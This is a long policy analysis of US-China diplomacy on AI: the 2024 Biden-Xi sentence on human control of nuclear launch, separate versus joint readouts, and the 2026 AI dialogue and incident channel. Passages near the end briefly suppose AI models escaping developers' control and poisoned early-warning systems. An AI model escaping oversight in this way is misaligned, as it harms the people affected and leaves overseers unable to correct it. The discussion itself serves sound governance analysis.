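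The wording would also be hard to agree on. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has observed that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many senses. The two governments could therefore endorse the phrase and draw different conclusions from it. They could also argue for months about whether a company had lost control of a model, whereas everyone would notice the start of a nuclear war. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favor a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiated commitments.

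Joint texts are also hard to negotiate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*, Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, said that Biden's three in-person summits with Xi produced no joint communiqué because such texts were too difficult to work out. The two governments did agree on one sentence about AI in November 2024, on keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls it the leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A channel would at least let officials clarify what each side means by losing control before their presidents sign a statement about it.

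## Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear launch

Biden and Xi published their one sentence about AI after meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. It concerned human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and American officials had wanted it for at least a year.

### A commitment China would not match

The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment. In a paper for the 2022 NPT Review Conference, they promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. That October, the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

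These three allies had little reason to fear one another's launch systems. Washington wanted the same assurance from China and Russia. Shortly before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. At the meeting, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, but they did not make the pledge.

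In early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the Western one. At the AI talks in Geneva on 14 May, American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. According to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, these were the two countries' first formal talks on AI, and they probably did not address nuclear decisions.

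Chinese officials have not explained why they held back. Their reluctance extended well beyond AI. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported resistance to any nuclear arms talks. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and argues that the larger powers should disarm first. In July 2024 it suspended arms control consultations because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. That month it also proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first, as China has promised since 1964. A government with that priority gains little from a promise of human control, because a human could still order a first strike.

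The Western wording may have been another obstacle because it covers actions that inform a decision, which would include at least some early warning. The Pentagon believed China was preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads landed. Such a force has to interpret satellite and radar data within minutes, and AI could help. China may not have wanted to promise anything about these systems or answer questions about them. This is a guess, but it fits the narrower sentence China eventually accepted.

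In September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul. China did not, although it had endorsed the text from the first such summit, in The Hague in 2023. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter in Lima described the Seoul document as a deal against using AI in nuclear launches and asked how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan, the national security adviser, said he couldn't speak for the Chinese, but that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside" and "we had this agreement today."

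### Four official accounts

The two governments issued no joint text in Lima. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The reporters Han and Yang filed the Chinese-language readout for Xinhua, China's state news agency. *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, from the newsletter Pekingnology, reprints the Chinese foreign ministry's English version beside the American readout. A ministry spokesperson then gave another account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

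| Account | On nuclear weapons | Calls for prudence in military AI? |
|---|---|---|
| American readout | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes |
| Chinese readout, in Chinese | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 (should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons) | No |
| Chinese readout, in English | "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
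| Chinese spokesperson's overview, in English | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes |

In the key sentence, the ten words from "maintain" to "weapons" are identical in all three English accounts, and the spokesperson also used the same verb as the American account. The accounts are therefore matching readouts, although Sullivan later called the result a joint statement.

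The Chinese original is slightly ambiguous. Its grammar also allows the reading "should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would extend human control to the use itself and not only the decision. The official English translation and the context both favour the ordinary reading, in which humans control the decision, and nobody seems to have attached importance to the other.

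The American and Chinese readouts differ more on the rest of the AI passage. In the American readout, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout omits both points and goes straight from promoting AI "for good and for all" to nuclear weapons. The spokesperson's overview includes both, so China did publicly accept them, but anyone who read only the main readout would not have known that.

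The sentence was also easy to miss in the Chinese readout, where it comes near the end, after long passages on Taiwan, trade and the South China Sea. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* found that the nuclear sentence was the only notable development in an American readout that largely repeated the one from Woodside. Still, the Chinese text circulated widely enough that a Zhengzhou city government website carried it. A short English item on the Chinese government's site, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), added "instead of AI" to the reference to human control over the decision.

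Xi also borrowed Reagan's phrasing from the 1985 sentence, which had become familiar enough for him to use in a complaint about American policy. In the English version of the Chinese readout, he told Biden that a new Cold War "should not be fought and cannot be won".

A vice-minister of science had spoken for China at Bletchley. The Lima statement came from Biden, who as president had sole authority to order an American nuclear strike, and Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's nuclear forces, so no officer in either country could think it came from another department.

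### What the sentence covers

The sentence is short enough to take apart word by word.

With "affirmed the need", the presidents expressed a judgement and promised nothing.

"Maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither government has to change anything.

The phrase "human control" does not specify which human or how much control. It might cover an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation to launch, or a submarine captain who has authority to launch if he loses contact with his capital.

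"The decision" is a single moment in a long process. Before it, people or machines detect an attack, assess it, and list possible responses. Afterwards, they transmit the order and carry it out.

The phrase "to use" leaves out threats and alerts, and it does not clearly cover a decision to stop a nuclear exchange. The phrase "nuclear weapons" leaves out armed drones. It also leaves out cyberattacks and conventional strikes on the other side's nuclear command, which could start a nuclear war.

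The sentence does not mention AI. Only the sentences around it make clear that the leaders wanted humans rather than AI to control nuclear launch.

| Stage | Western commitments of 2022 | Lima, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning and intelligence | Covered where critical to informing a decision | Not covered |
| Advice on targets and responses | Covered where critical to informing a decision | Not covered |
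| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Carrying out the order | Covered where critical | Not clearly covered |
| Decision to stop | Covered by the American commitment | Not clearly covered |

In Lima, the United States accepted a weaker commitment from China than the one it had already made on its own. Even the Western commitments allow AI in the earlier stages, as long as humans stay involved.

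Nobody outside a government can check whether humans still control its nuclear launch decisions. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't detect a software change that automates those decisions while the same officers stay at their desks. Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and what they learned could help an enemy disable those systems. The two presidents did not arrange inspections, exchanges of information or further meetings on the subject.

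### How a machine can shape a human decision

Suppose a president relies on an AI system that combines satellite and radar data to detect missile attacks. It detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet night in a thousand. On a given night during a crisis, the chance of a real attack is one in 10,000.

In a million such nights there would be 100 real attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. So when the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is 99 in about 1,099, or 9 per cent. A president who has heard that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may well think the chance is 99 per cent.

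She asks for confirmation, and a second screen also shows an attack. If the second screen uses an independent system with the same error rates, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and about one of the 1,000 false alarms, so the chance of a real attack is now about 99 per cent. But suppose both screens display the output of the same AI model, and nobody has told her. She has ten minutes to decide and orders a launch, although the second alarm added no evidence and the chance of a real attack is still 9 per cent.

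The president complied fully with the Lima statement because a human controlled that decision, but the error that mattered occurred before she was involved.

In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of five incoming American missiles. He reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar had detected nothing. He could question the warning because he saw the satellite and radar information separately and had his own reasons to doubt the satellite warning.

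Real systems would have further problems. There is little data for training an AI system to recognise a nuclear attack, as Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani point out in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A system that does well in simulations may therefore fail in a real crisis. An enemy could tamper with the training data so that the system ignored certain threats. Operators under pressure may trust a machine's advice too much because it seems more objective than a colleague's.

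Governments want AI for this supporting role. A few weeks before the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, who commanded American nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. China has published much less about its plans.

### Was it too easy?

Sullivan's own remarks make it easy to argue that the agreement was not the big victory for Biden that GZERO Media called it. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, he said that he did not believe there was an imminent risk, and that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Neither president had any obvious reason to want that, since human control of launch protects his own authority. China had also long kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime, so few were ready for a computer to launch.

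Sullivan defended the agreement by saying "you need to start somewhere". He thought it would be dangerous in the long term if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. On this view, even an easy agreement removes a doubt about the other side and gives officials something to build on.

The restraint game can test both views if restraint means leaving the launch decision to a person and racing means giving it to a machine. If the agreement was easy, the payoffs differ from those of the original game. Suppose North earns 9 if both sides keep humans in charge, 5 if only South automates, 4 if only North does, and 0 if both do. North then does better with a human whatever South does (9 against 4, or 5 against 0). It doesn't need any confidence in South, so the Lima sentence changes nobody's conduct.

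The sentence can matter only if a government would want to automate nuclear launch because its rival might. That is conceivable, since a rival with automated launch might destroy a command bunker before the people inside had finished discussing the warning. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order after an attack had killed the leadership, though it kept a small crew in the process. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated response system based on AI. A Chinese planner who read their article had some reason to wonder whether the United States would build one.

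In the version of the restraint game that applies here, a side that restrains alone loses 100 points, so North will restrain only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that South will too. If it is only 97 per cent sure, it will automate, even though it thinks South almost certainly won't. South's signature would change North's mind only if it cut the remaining doubt from 3 per cent to below 1 per cent. For that, a government secretly planning to automate would have to be less than about a third as likely to sign as one with no such plan. But either kind of government can sign without giving anything up, and nobody can check whether it keeps its word, so Aumann's objection is strongest here.

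Those who call the agreement easy are probably right about launch itself. The better argument for the Lima agreement is that it ended China's silence. After three nuclear powers had made the commitment and asked China to match it, outsiders could take its refusal as a sign that it wanted to keep the option of automating launch. Russia had drawn a similar conclusion from American silence in 2018. Xi's endorsement removed that reason for suspicion. It also meant that Chinese officers who wanted to automate would have to argue against a published position.

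Less has come of the hope for a channel. The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office two months later, and Trump and Xi did not agree to set up a channel on AI safety until September 2026.

### Russia, the summits and the United Nations

Russia did not join the Lima affirmation or issue an equivalent. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which is close to what Biden and Xi affirmed, but the doctrine does not mention AI.

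The military AI summits did not fill the gap. The third summit was late, according to the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed the declaration. China again did not endorse it, and neither did the United States, which had endorsed the text from the Seoul summit.

In October 2025, Mexico introduced a draft resolution on the subject at the United Nations. Its delegate stressed that the draft would create no new mechanism and cost nothing, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). On 1 December, the full General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with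 44 abstentions.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the Lima wording as an affirmation by China and the United States and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It also notes the French and British commitment, but attributes no such statement to Russia, alone among the five nuclear-weapon states. By quoting the words that the two readouts shared, the resolution gives other governments a single document to cite, which Biden and Xi had not provided.

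But they asked for much more than Biden and Xi had affirmed. They demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure it. Their concerns included machines distorting the information leaders receive and shortening the time they have to respond, as in the example above.

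No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, also speaking for Britain and the United States, complained in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. China's reasoning was similar, according to RSIS.

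Some of the criticism came from supporters. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025, also an automatic transcript), the Swiss delegate welcomed the resolution but said it neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition and that the nuclear powers had still refused to support the resolution.

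Four of the five nuclear-weapon states had publicly accepted human control, but none of the four would vote for a resolution demanding it. These positions can be consistent, because a government can reserve the final launch decision for a person and still want AI throughout the rest of the system. The votes suggest that Biden and Xi were able to agree on the Lima sentence only because it was narrow.

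### After Biden

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he had received no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward. In the defence act of December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The Trump administration has since supported the principle of human control. In the explanation of October 2025, the United States, Britain and France reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to it, using the broader wording of 2022, which also covers actions that inform a decision.

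The administration has not, however, publicly repeated the Lima sentence together with China. Its 2025 statement, made jointly with two allies, did not mention Lima and explained a vote against the resolution that quoted the sentence. The administration also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare quotes the American delegation's warning that the broader resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

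A Chinese official can therefore be fairly confident that Washington still wants a person to make the launch decision, but has to infer this from statements addressed to others. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons.

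## When each government publishes its own account, from Shanghai to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each time their governments published separate accounts. Bessent's claim about military AI was a one-sided report because the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not include it. The two governments have long published statements they don't agree on. Their first major diplomatic text, in 1972, largely recorded their disagreements.

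### Two positions in one document

Richard Nixon spent a week in China in February 1972, when the United States still recognised the rival government in Taiwan. At the end of the visit the two sides issued the Shanghai Communiqué. In much of this joint text, each government stated its own views on Vietnam, Korea and Taiwan, and neither tried to soften the other's.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had brought a conventional draft to Beijing the previous October. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, rejected it on Mao's instructions, because he thought nobody would believe that two governments that had been enemies for two decades were suddenly in harmony. By his own account, Kissinger was taken aback, then saw the advantages of stating disagreements openly. Each side's allies could see that it had not abandoned them. Readers also had more reason to believe the few points the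 two governments made jointly, such as their opposition to any country's "hegemony" in Asia, because the governments had not hidden their differences.

Taiwan was the hardest subject. China declared that the island was one of its provinces. The United States said it "acknowledges" that all Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that "there is but one China and that Taiwan is a part of China". It said it did not challenge that position and reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement.

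In the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, the United States acknowledged the Chinese claim that Taiwan is part of China without agreeing with it. Washington could tell its allies that it had only described what Chinese people believed, while Beijing could tell its own people that the Americans had stopped disputing the claim. After 1972 it was common knowledge that the United States knew of the claim and would not argue with it, but had not endorsed it.

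The Chinese wording for "acknowledges" later changed. In 1972 it was 认识到, roughly "is aware". When the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text again used "acknowledges", but the Chinese text used 承认, which can also mean "recognises". Senators noticed, and Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told them that the United States regarded the English word as binding. The description is also less accurate than it was in 1972, when the government in Taipei claimed to be the government of all China and ruled the island under martial law. Taiwan has since become a democracy, and many people there no longer think of themselves as Chinese at all.

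### Signing now and arguing later

Deliberate ambiguity of this kind lets two governments agree when no clear sentence would be acceptable to both. Suppose a vague text is worth 20 points to each of them now, but there is a one in ten chance that events will later force them to settle what it means, and the vagueness will then make their quarrel 100 points worse. The expected loss is 10 points, so both should sign. If the extra damage were 300 points, the expected loss would be 30 and neither should sign. A leader who expects to leave office before the quarrel may sign anyway.

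The United States and China would have quarrelled over Taiwan with or without a communiqué, so only the damage that the communiqué added counts against it. How much damage a text adds depends mostly on whether each side knows that the other reads it differently. Both governments knew this when they issued the Shanghai Communiqué in February 1972. When Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles three months later, each side could suppose that the other shared its reading of "unilateral advantage".

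By that standard, the Shanghai wording was worthwhile. It helped two hostile governments work together against the Soviet Union and, seven years later, open embassies. But they left American arms sales to Taiwan unsettled in 1979. In a 1982 communiqué, the United States said it intended to reduce the sales gradually but gave no date. The sales continue, and China gave them as its reason for suspending nuclear arms control consultations in July 2024.

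### Beijing: one phrase, two relationships

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Both governments said afterwards that they would build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Nuclear specialists use that term for a situation in which neither side gains much by striking first or by building more weapons, but neither government seems to have had mainly that meaning in mind.

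In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 17 May, the White House said the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity", and the document's title promised historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry. In Beijing's account, as To Vima described it in a Wall Street Journal article, the phrase meant a framework lasting several years, through which Xi hoped to make Trump more predictable for the rest of his term and beyond. Liu compared the two accounts in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*. She thought Washington had come away advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine, and she called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

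The accounts also differed in what they left out. The White House's first readout covered fentanyl, farm purchases and Iran but omitted Taiwan, which was at the centre of the Chinese readout, according to Fox News. The two governments' lists also differed over a dialogue on AI, which both announced only in September. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina, specialists saw an "uncertain promise" in the new channels for consultation. An analyst at Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, counted few major new deals and predicted that the two governments would manage their conflicts rather than resolve them.

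The dispute over the phrase then turned to what strategic stability should be based on. By the Chinese account, the presidents agreed at their September summit to base it on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House had used the last two words in May, and "respect" was now added before them. Diao Daming of Renmin University told Chinese state radio that respect meant respecting each other's social system, path of development and core interests. Beijing counts Taiwan as the first of its core interests. Chinese officials could therefore cite "respect" when objecting to the next arms sale, even if American officials had thought the word was a courtesy.

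Bessent and the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner in New York on 10 November. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Xie used the full Chinese formula. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as speaking of a constructive relationship "on the basis of balance and reciprocity". He also credited the two presidents with a friendship founded on mutual respect, but that remark was about their personal relationship and made no commitment on Taiwan. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he attributed "balance and reciprocity" to both presidents. For him, balance included Americans producing more of what they consume and China consuming more of what it produces.

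So it is common knowledge that both governments want to be seen building something called strategic stability, or at least a constructive relationship, but there is no common knowledge of what would count as damaging it. The ambiguity is closer to the Shanghai Communiqué's than to that of the Basic Principles, because each side states its version in public, where the other's officials can read it. In 1972, though, anyone could find both positions in a single document, while in 2026 they had to collect them from fact sheets, radio programmes and after-dinner speeches.

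### Washington: how a one-sided report became a matching one

The AI dialogue and the incident-reporting channel show how quickly the form of an agreement can change. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. The next day he told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, described the hotline as a proposal and noted that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

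Chinese officials confirmed only part of this. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a state news agency report carried by China Daily, called the exchanges candid and constructive. According to Chinese state television, a commerce ministry spokesman said on 24 September that He and Bessent had held their first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations. The spokesman did not mention a hotline.

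The White House published its account of the summit just before midnight on Friday 25 September, Washington time. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Beijing had no immediate comment. Less than five hours after the White House account appeared, Xinhua had posted a Chinese text listing eight agreed outcomes, including the dialogue and the channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) provided an English list the same day.

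ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two governments' English sentences one after the other.

| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
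| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | "For SI incidents" | "For AI incidents" |

The sentences are so alike that officials must have agreed on the wording together, then let each government put its own label on it. These matching readouts make the existence of the dialogue and the plan for a channel common knowledge nearly as well as a joint text would.

The two governments' accounts give less support to the name. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported for the news site Axios that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua wrote "AI" throughout in English and 人工智能, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, in Chinese. According to the Chinese account, Xi was still saying "AI" in Shenzhen two months later. Anyone can check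 the White House's claim against what China publishes, and the Chinese accounts don't support it. Xi may have agreed only not to object to Trump's use of the term.

The label may matter more than it seems. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so by its usage the two sentences cover the same thing. But most specialists use the word for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. A company lawyer in California might well decide that a misbehaving customer service agent was not an "SI incident", while someone in Beijing might decide that it was an "AI incident". Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House had not said what would count as an incident. The Chinese list did not define the term either.

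The two governments' accounts differed more on other items. The White House reported that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, but Xinhua's list of eight outcomes does not include coal. In May, the White House had said both leaders agreed that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon". In September, Xinhua said Iran should "honor its commitment" not to develop one, which implies that Iran has already made that promise and might be keeping it. An American negotiator who relied on the White House wording to win Chinese votes at the United Nations might not get them.

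### Shenzhen: an agreement in one account

The presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which says Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more about AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua did not report that Trump agreed or replied.

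Xinhua did report agreement elsewhere, writing that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. Chinese readouts are carefully worded, so a reader in Washington should assume that the difference between "Xi said" and "the two sides agreed" is intentional.

Bessent gave his version to CNBC the next day, after flying home. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

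These commitments differ slightly. A drone that picks out and hits one truck has carried out a military decision, but hardly a major operation. Bessent's first sentence would require a person to take part, but the others might not. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima for nuclear weapons, since an officer who watches a list of targets scroll past is involved. The reported agreement may therefore require less of the people in charge of the weapons than the Lima sentence does, even though it is broader.

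No Chinese official appears to have confirmed the reported agreement by early December. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. At least two explanations are plausible. Xi may have agreed in the room but preferred not to publish, because he did not want to commit publicly to limits on the autonomous weapons his armed forces are developing. Or he may have stated his general principle about human control, and Trump may have said that he felt the same way. Bessent had told the New York dinner that he hoped to discuss keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and he may have understood this exchange as an agreement about warfare.

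Silence from Beijing should make an observer less confident that Xi agreed to what Bessent described, but it should not convince her that he didn't. Suppose she initially put the chance that he had agreed at 70 per cent. If he had, she would expect China to stay silent 40 per cent of the time and confirm the agreement the other 60 per cent. If he had not, she would expect silence 90 per cent of the time, because contradicting a treasury secretary on television would spoil a successful summit. After two weeks of silence, her estimate should fall to about 51 per cent. The Lima precedent is a reason not to go lower, because there too the main Chinese readout omitted points about military AI that a foreign ministry spokesperson accepted in a separate account.

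China also issued one-sided reports. According to Xinhua, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". That has been the usual American wording for decades, so the report is plausible, but Beijing had its own reasons to include the statement in its readout.

### What each government can safely assume

| Item in 2026 | Form of publication | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
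| A relationship of "strategic stability" | Matching readouts | What it rests on, and what would breach it |
| An AI dialogue | Matching readouts | Its agenda and who attends |
| A channel for incidents | Matching readouts | What an incident is, and when to report one |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | One-sided report (American) | Very little, since China doesn't |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi's own view in the Chinese readout | Whether Trump endorsed it in Shenzhen |
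| Humans in military decisions | One-sided report (American) | Whether Xi agreed, and to which version |

Washington can count on China's public acceptance that AI carries risks the two countries should discuss, and on Xi's repeated statements that people should stay in control of AI. But it cannot assume that anyone in the Chinese armed forces has heard of an agreement about military decisions, let alone been ordered to follow one.

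Beijing is in a slightly better position because a senior American official has said on television that the United States agrees not to let AI act alone in major military operations. Chinese diplomats can quote that statement whenever the Pentagon announces a new autonomous weapon, while their own government has said nothing that anyone can quote in reply. When only one government reports an agreement, the report commits that government more than the other. Bessent presented the agreement as a major achievement of Trump's trip, but in practice he may have made a unilateral American promise.

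It isn't a very firm one. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the US side in AI talks with China, but he has no authority over the armed forces. Chinese officials would learn more from the same sentence if the president said it or a Pentagon directive included it.

### The case for separate accounts, and the trouble with them

Separate accounts are quicker to produce than a joint statement. The Geneva statement of 1985 took a night of drafting, and Biden and Xi never managed a joint text, but in Washington the two governments published their accounts within hours of each other. They had to agree on a few sentences about AI, but not on how to describe Iran, coal or their relations as a whole.

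Separate accounts also spare both leaders embarrassment. Trump could announce that the world's second power had adopted his name for AI, and Xi could keep using the old one. A joint text would have forced them to choose, and quite possibly there would then have been no dialogue on AI at all. Each government can also put Taiwan at the centre of its account or leave it out. The Shanghai Communiqué gave the two sides some of this freedom within one document, but Zhou and Kissinger needed several rounds of talks to produce it.

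When each government publishes its own account, either side can later say it never agreed. If the United States accused China of letting an AI system choose targets on its own, Beijing could truthfully reply that it had published no commitment against doing so. With a joint text, Beijing would have to argue about what the words meant, so the dispute would at least be about the commitment itself.

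False confidence is more dangerous than denial because nobody notices it until it matters. In the earlier restraint game, North should hold back only if it is more than 7/8 sure that South will. Suppose North's officials read their own government's report of an agreement and conclude that South is 90 per cent likely to restrain. But South's leader agreed only to a general principle, and the true probability is 60 per cent. North holds back, expecting a payoff of 8.1. At the true probability, restraint is worth 5.4 and racing would have been worth 7.6, so North would have done better with no report.

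Separate accounts make this mistake more likely. An American who has seen only Bessent's interview believes there is an agreement on military AI, while a Chinese reader who has seen only Xinhua's readout has no reason to think so. Each may also assume the other has the same information, and so far there is no matching sentence about Shenzhen from which they could learn otherwise.

Separate accounts seem a sensible choice for the September outcomes. The two governments wanted to establish that talks would happen, and they published that in nearly identical words. Separate accounts suit an understanding about weapons much less well. Its value depends entirely on what each side expects the other's armed forces to do, and here one side has published nothing.

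### What a channel has to do

A declaration has most of its effect on the day it is published, when people learn what the leaders have endorsed and can start quoting it. An incident channel becomes useful only later, when an official in one capital sends a particular fact to an official in the other who is awake, believes the message and knows what to do with it.

Journalists compared the September plan with the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline, which Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963, was a teletype link, and operators sent each other test messages around the clock to check that it worked. The American and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but its record is less encouraging. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, and Beijing declined. Xinhua reported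 that the two militaries agreed at the September summit to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

An AI channel could still be valuable, because a runaway system may be hard to tell from an attack. Suppose software from the United States starts shutting down power stations in China. Chinese officials at first see a 30 per cent chance of a deliberate attack and a 70 per cent chance that an American model has escaped its developer's control. After a real accident, they would expect Washington to warn them quickly 80 per cent of the time. A deliberate attacker might send a false warning to cover itself, but only 20 per cent of the time, because any warning helps the victim limit the damage. If a warning arrives, the officials should lower their estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack to about 10 per cent.

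If no warning arrives, it should rise to about 63 per cent. Without a channel, Chinese officials would have learned little from silence. Once both governments have promised to report incidents, a failure to report looks like guilt, even if the company concerned hadn't noticed anything or was still arguing with its lawyers. A badly run channel could make a crisis worse than no channel would, which is why the definitions that neither government supplied in September are so important.

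Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, said the November talks should settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't comply. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been short in September, so the two governments had left such specifics for later. Bessent's list overlapped with this one. He wanted protocols for agents that escape control and for non-state actors, including those in cyberspace.

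But the two sides differ on who else should take part. Yuyuan Tantian wanted other countries to have a voice. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump had said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

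Progress since then is hard to see. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He still spoke of the channel as something they had agreed to set up. Two weeks later the Chinese magazine Caixin ran a commentary by Gilad Abiri proposing that the dialogue next take up the duties of developers before they release a system. The photo caption described the next round only as scheduled for November.

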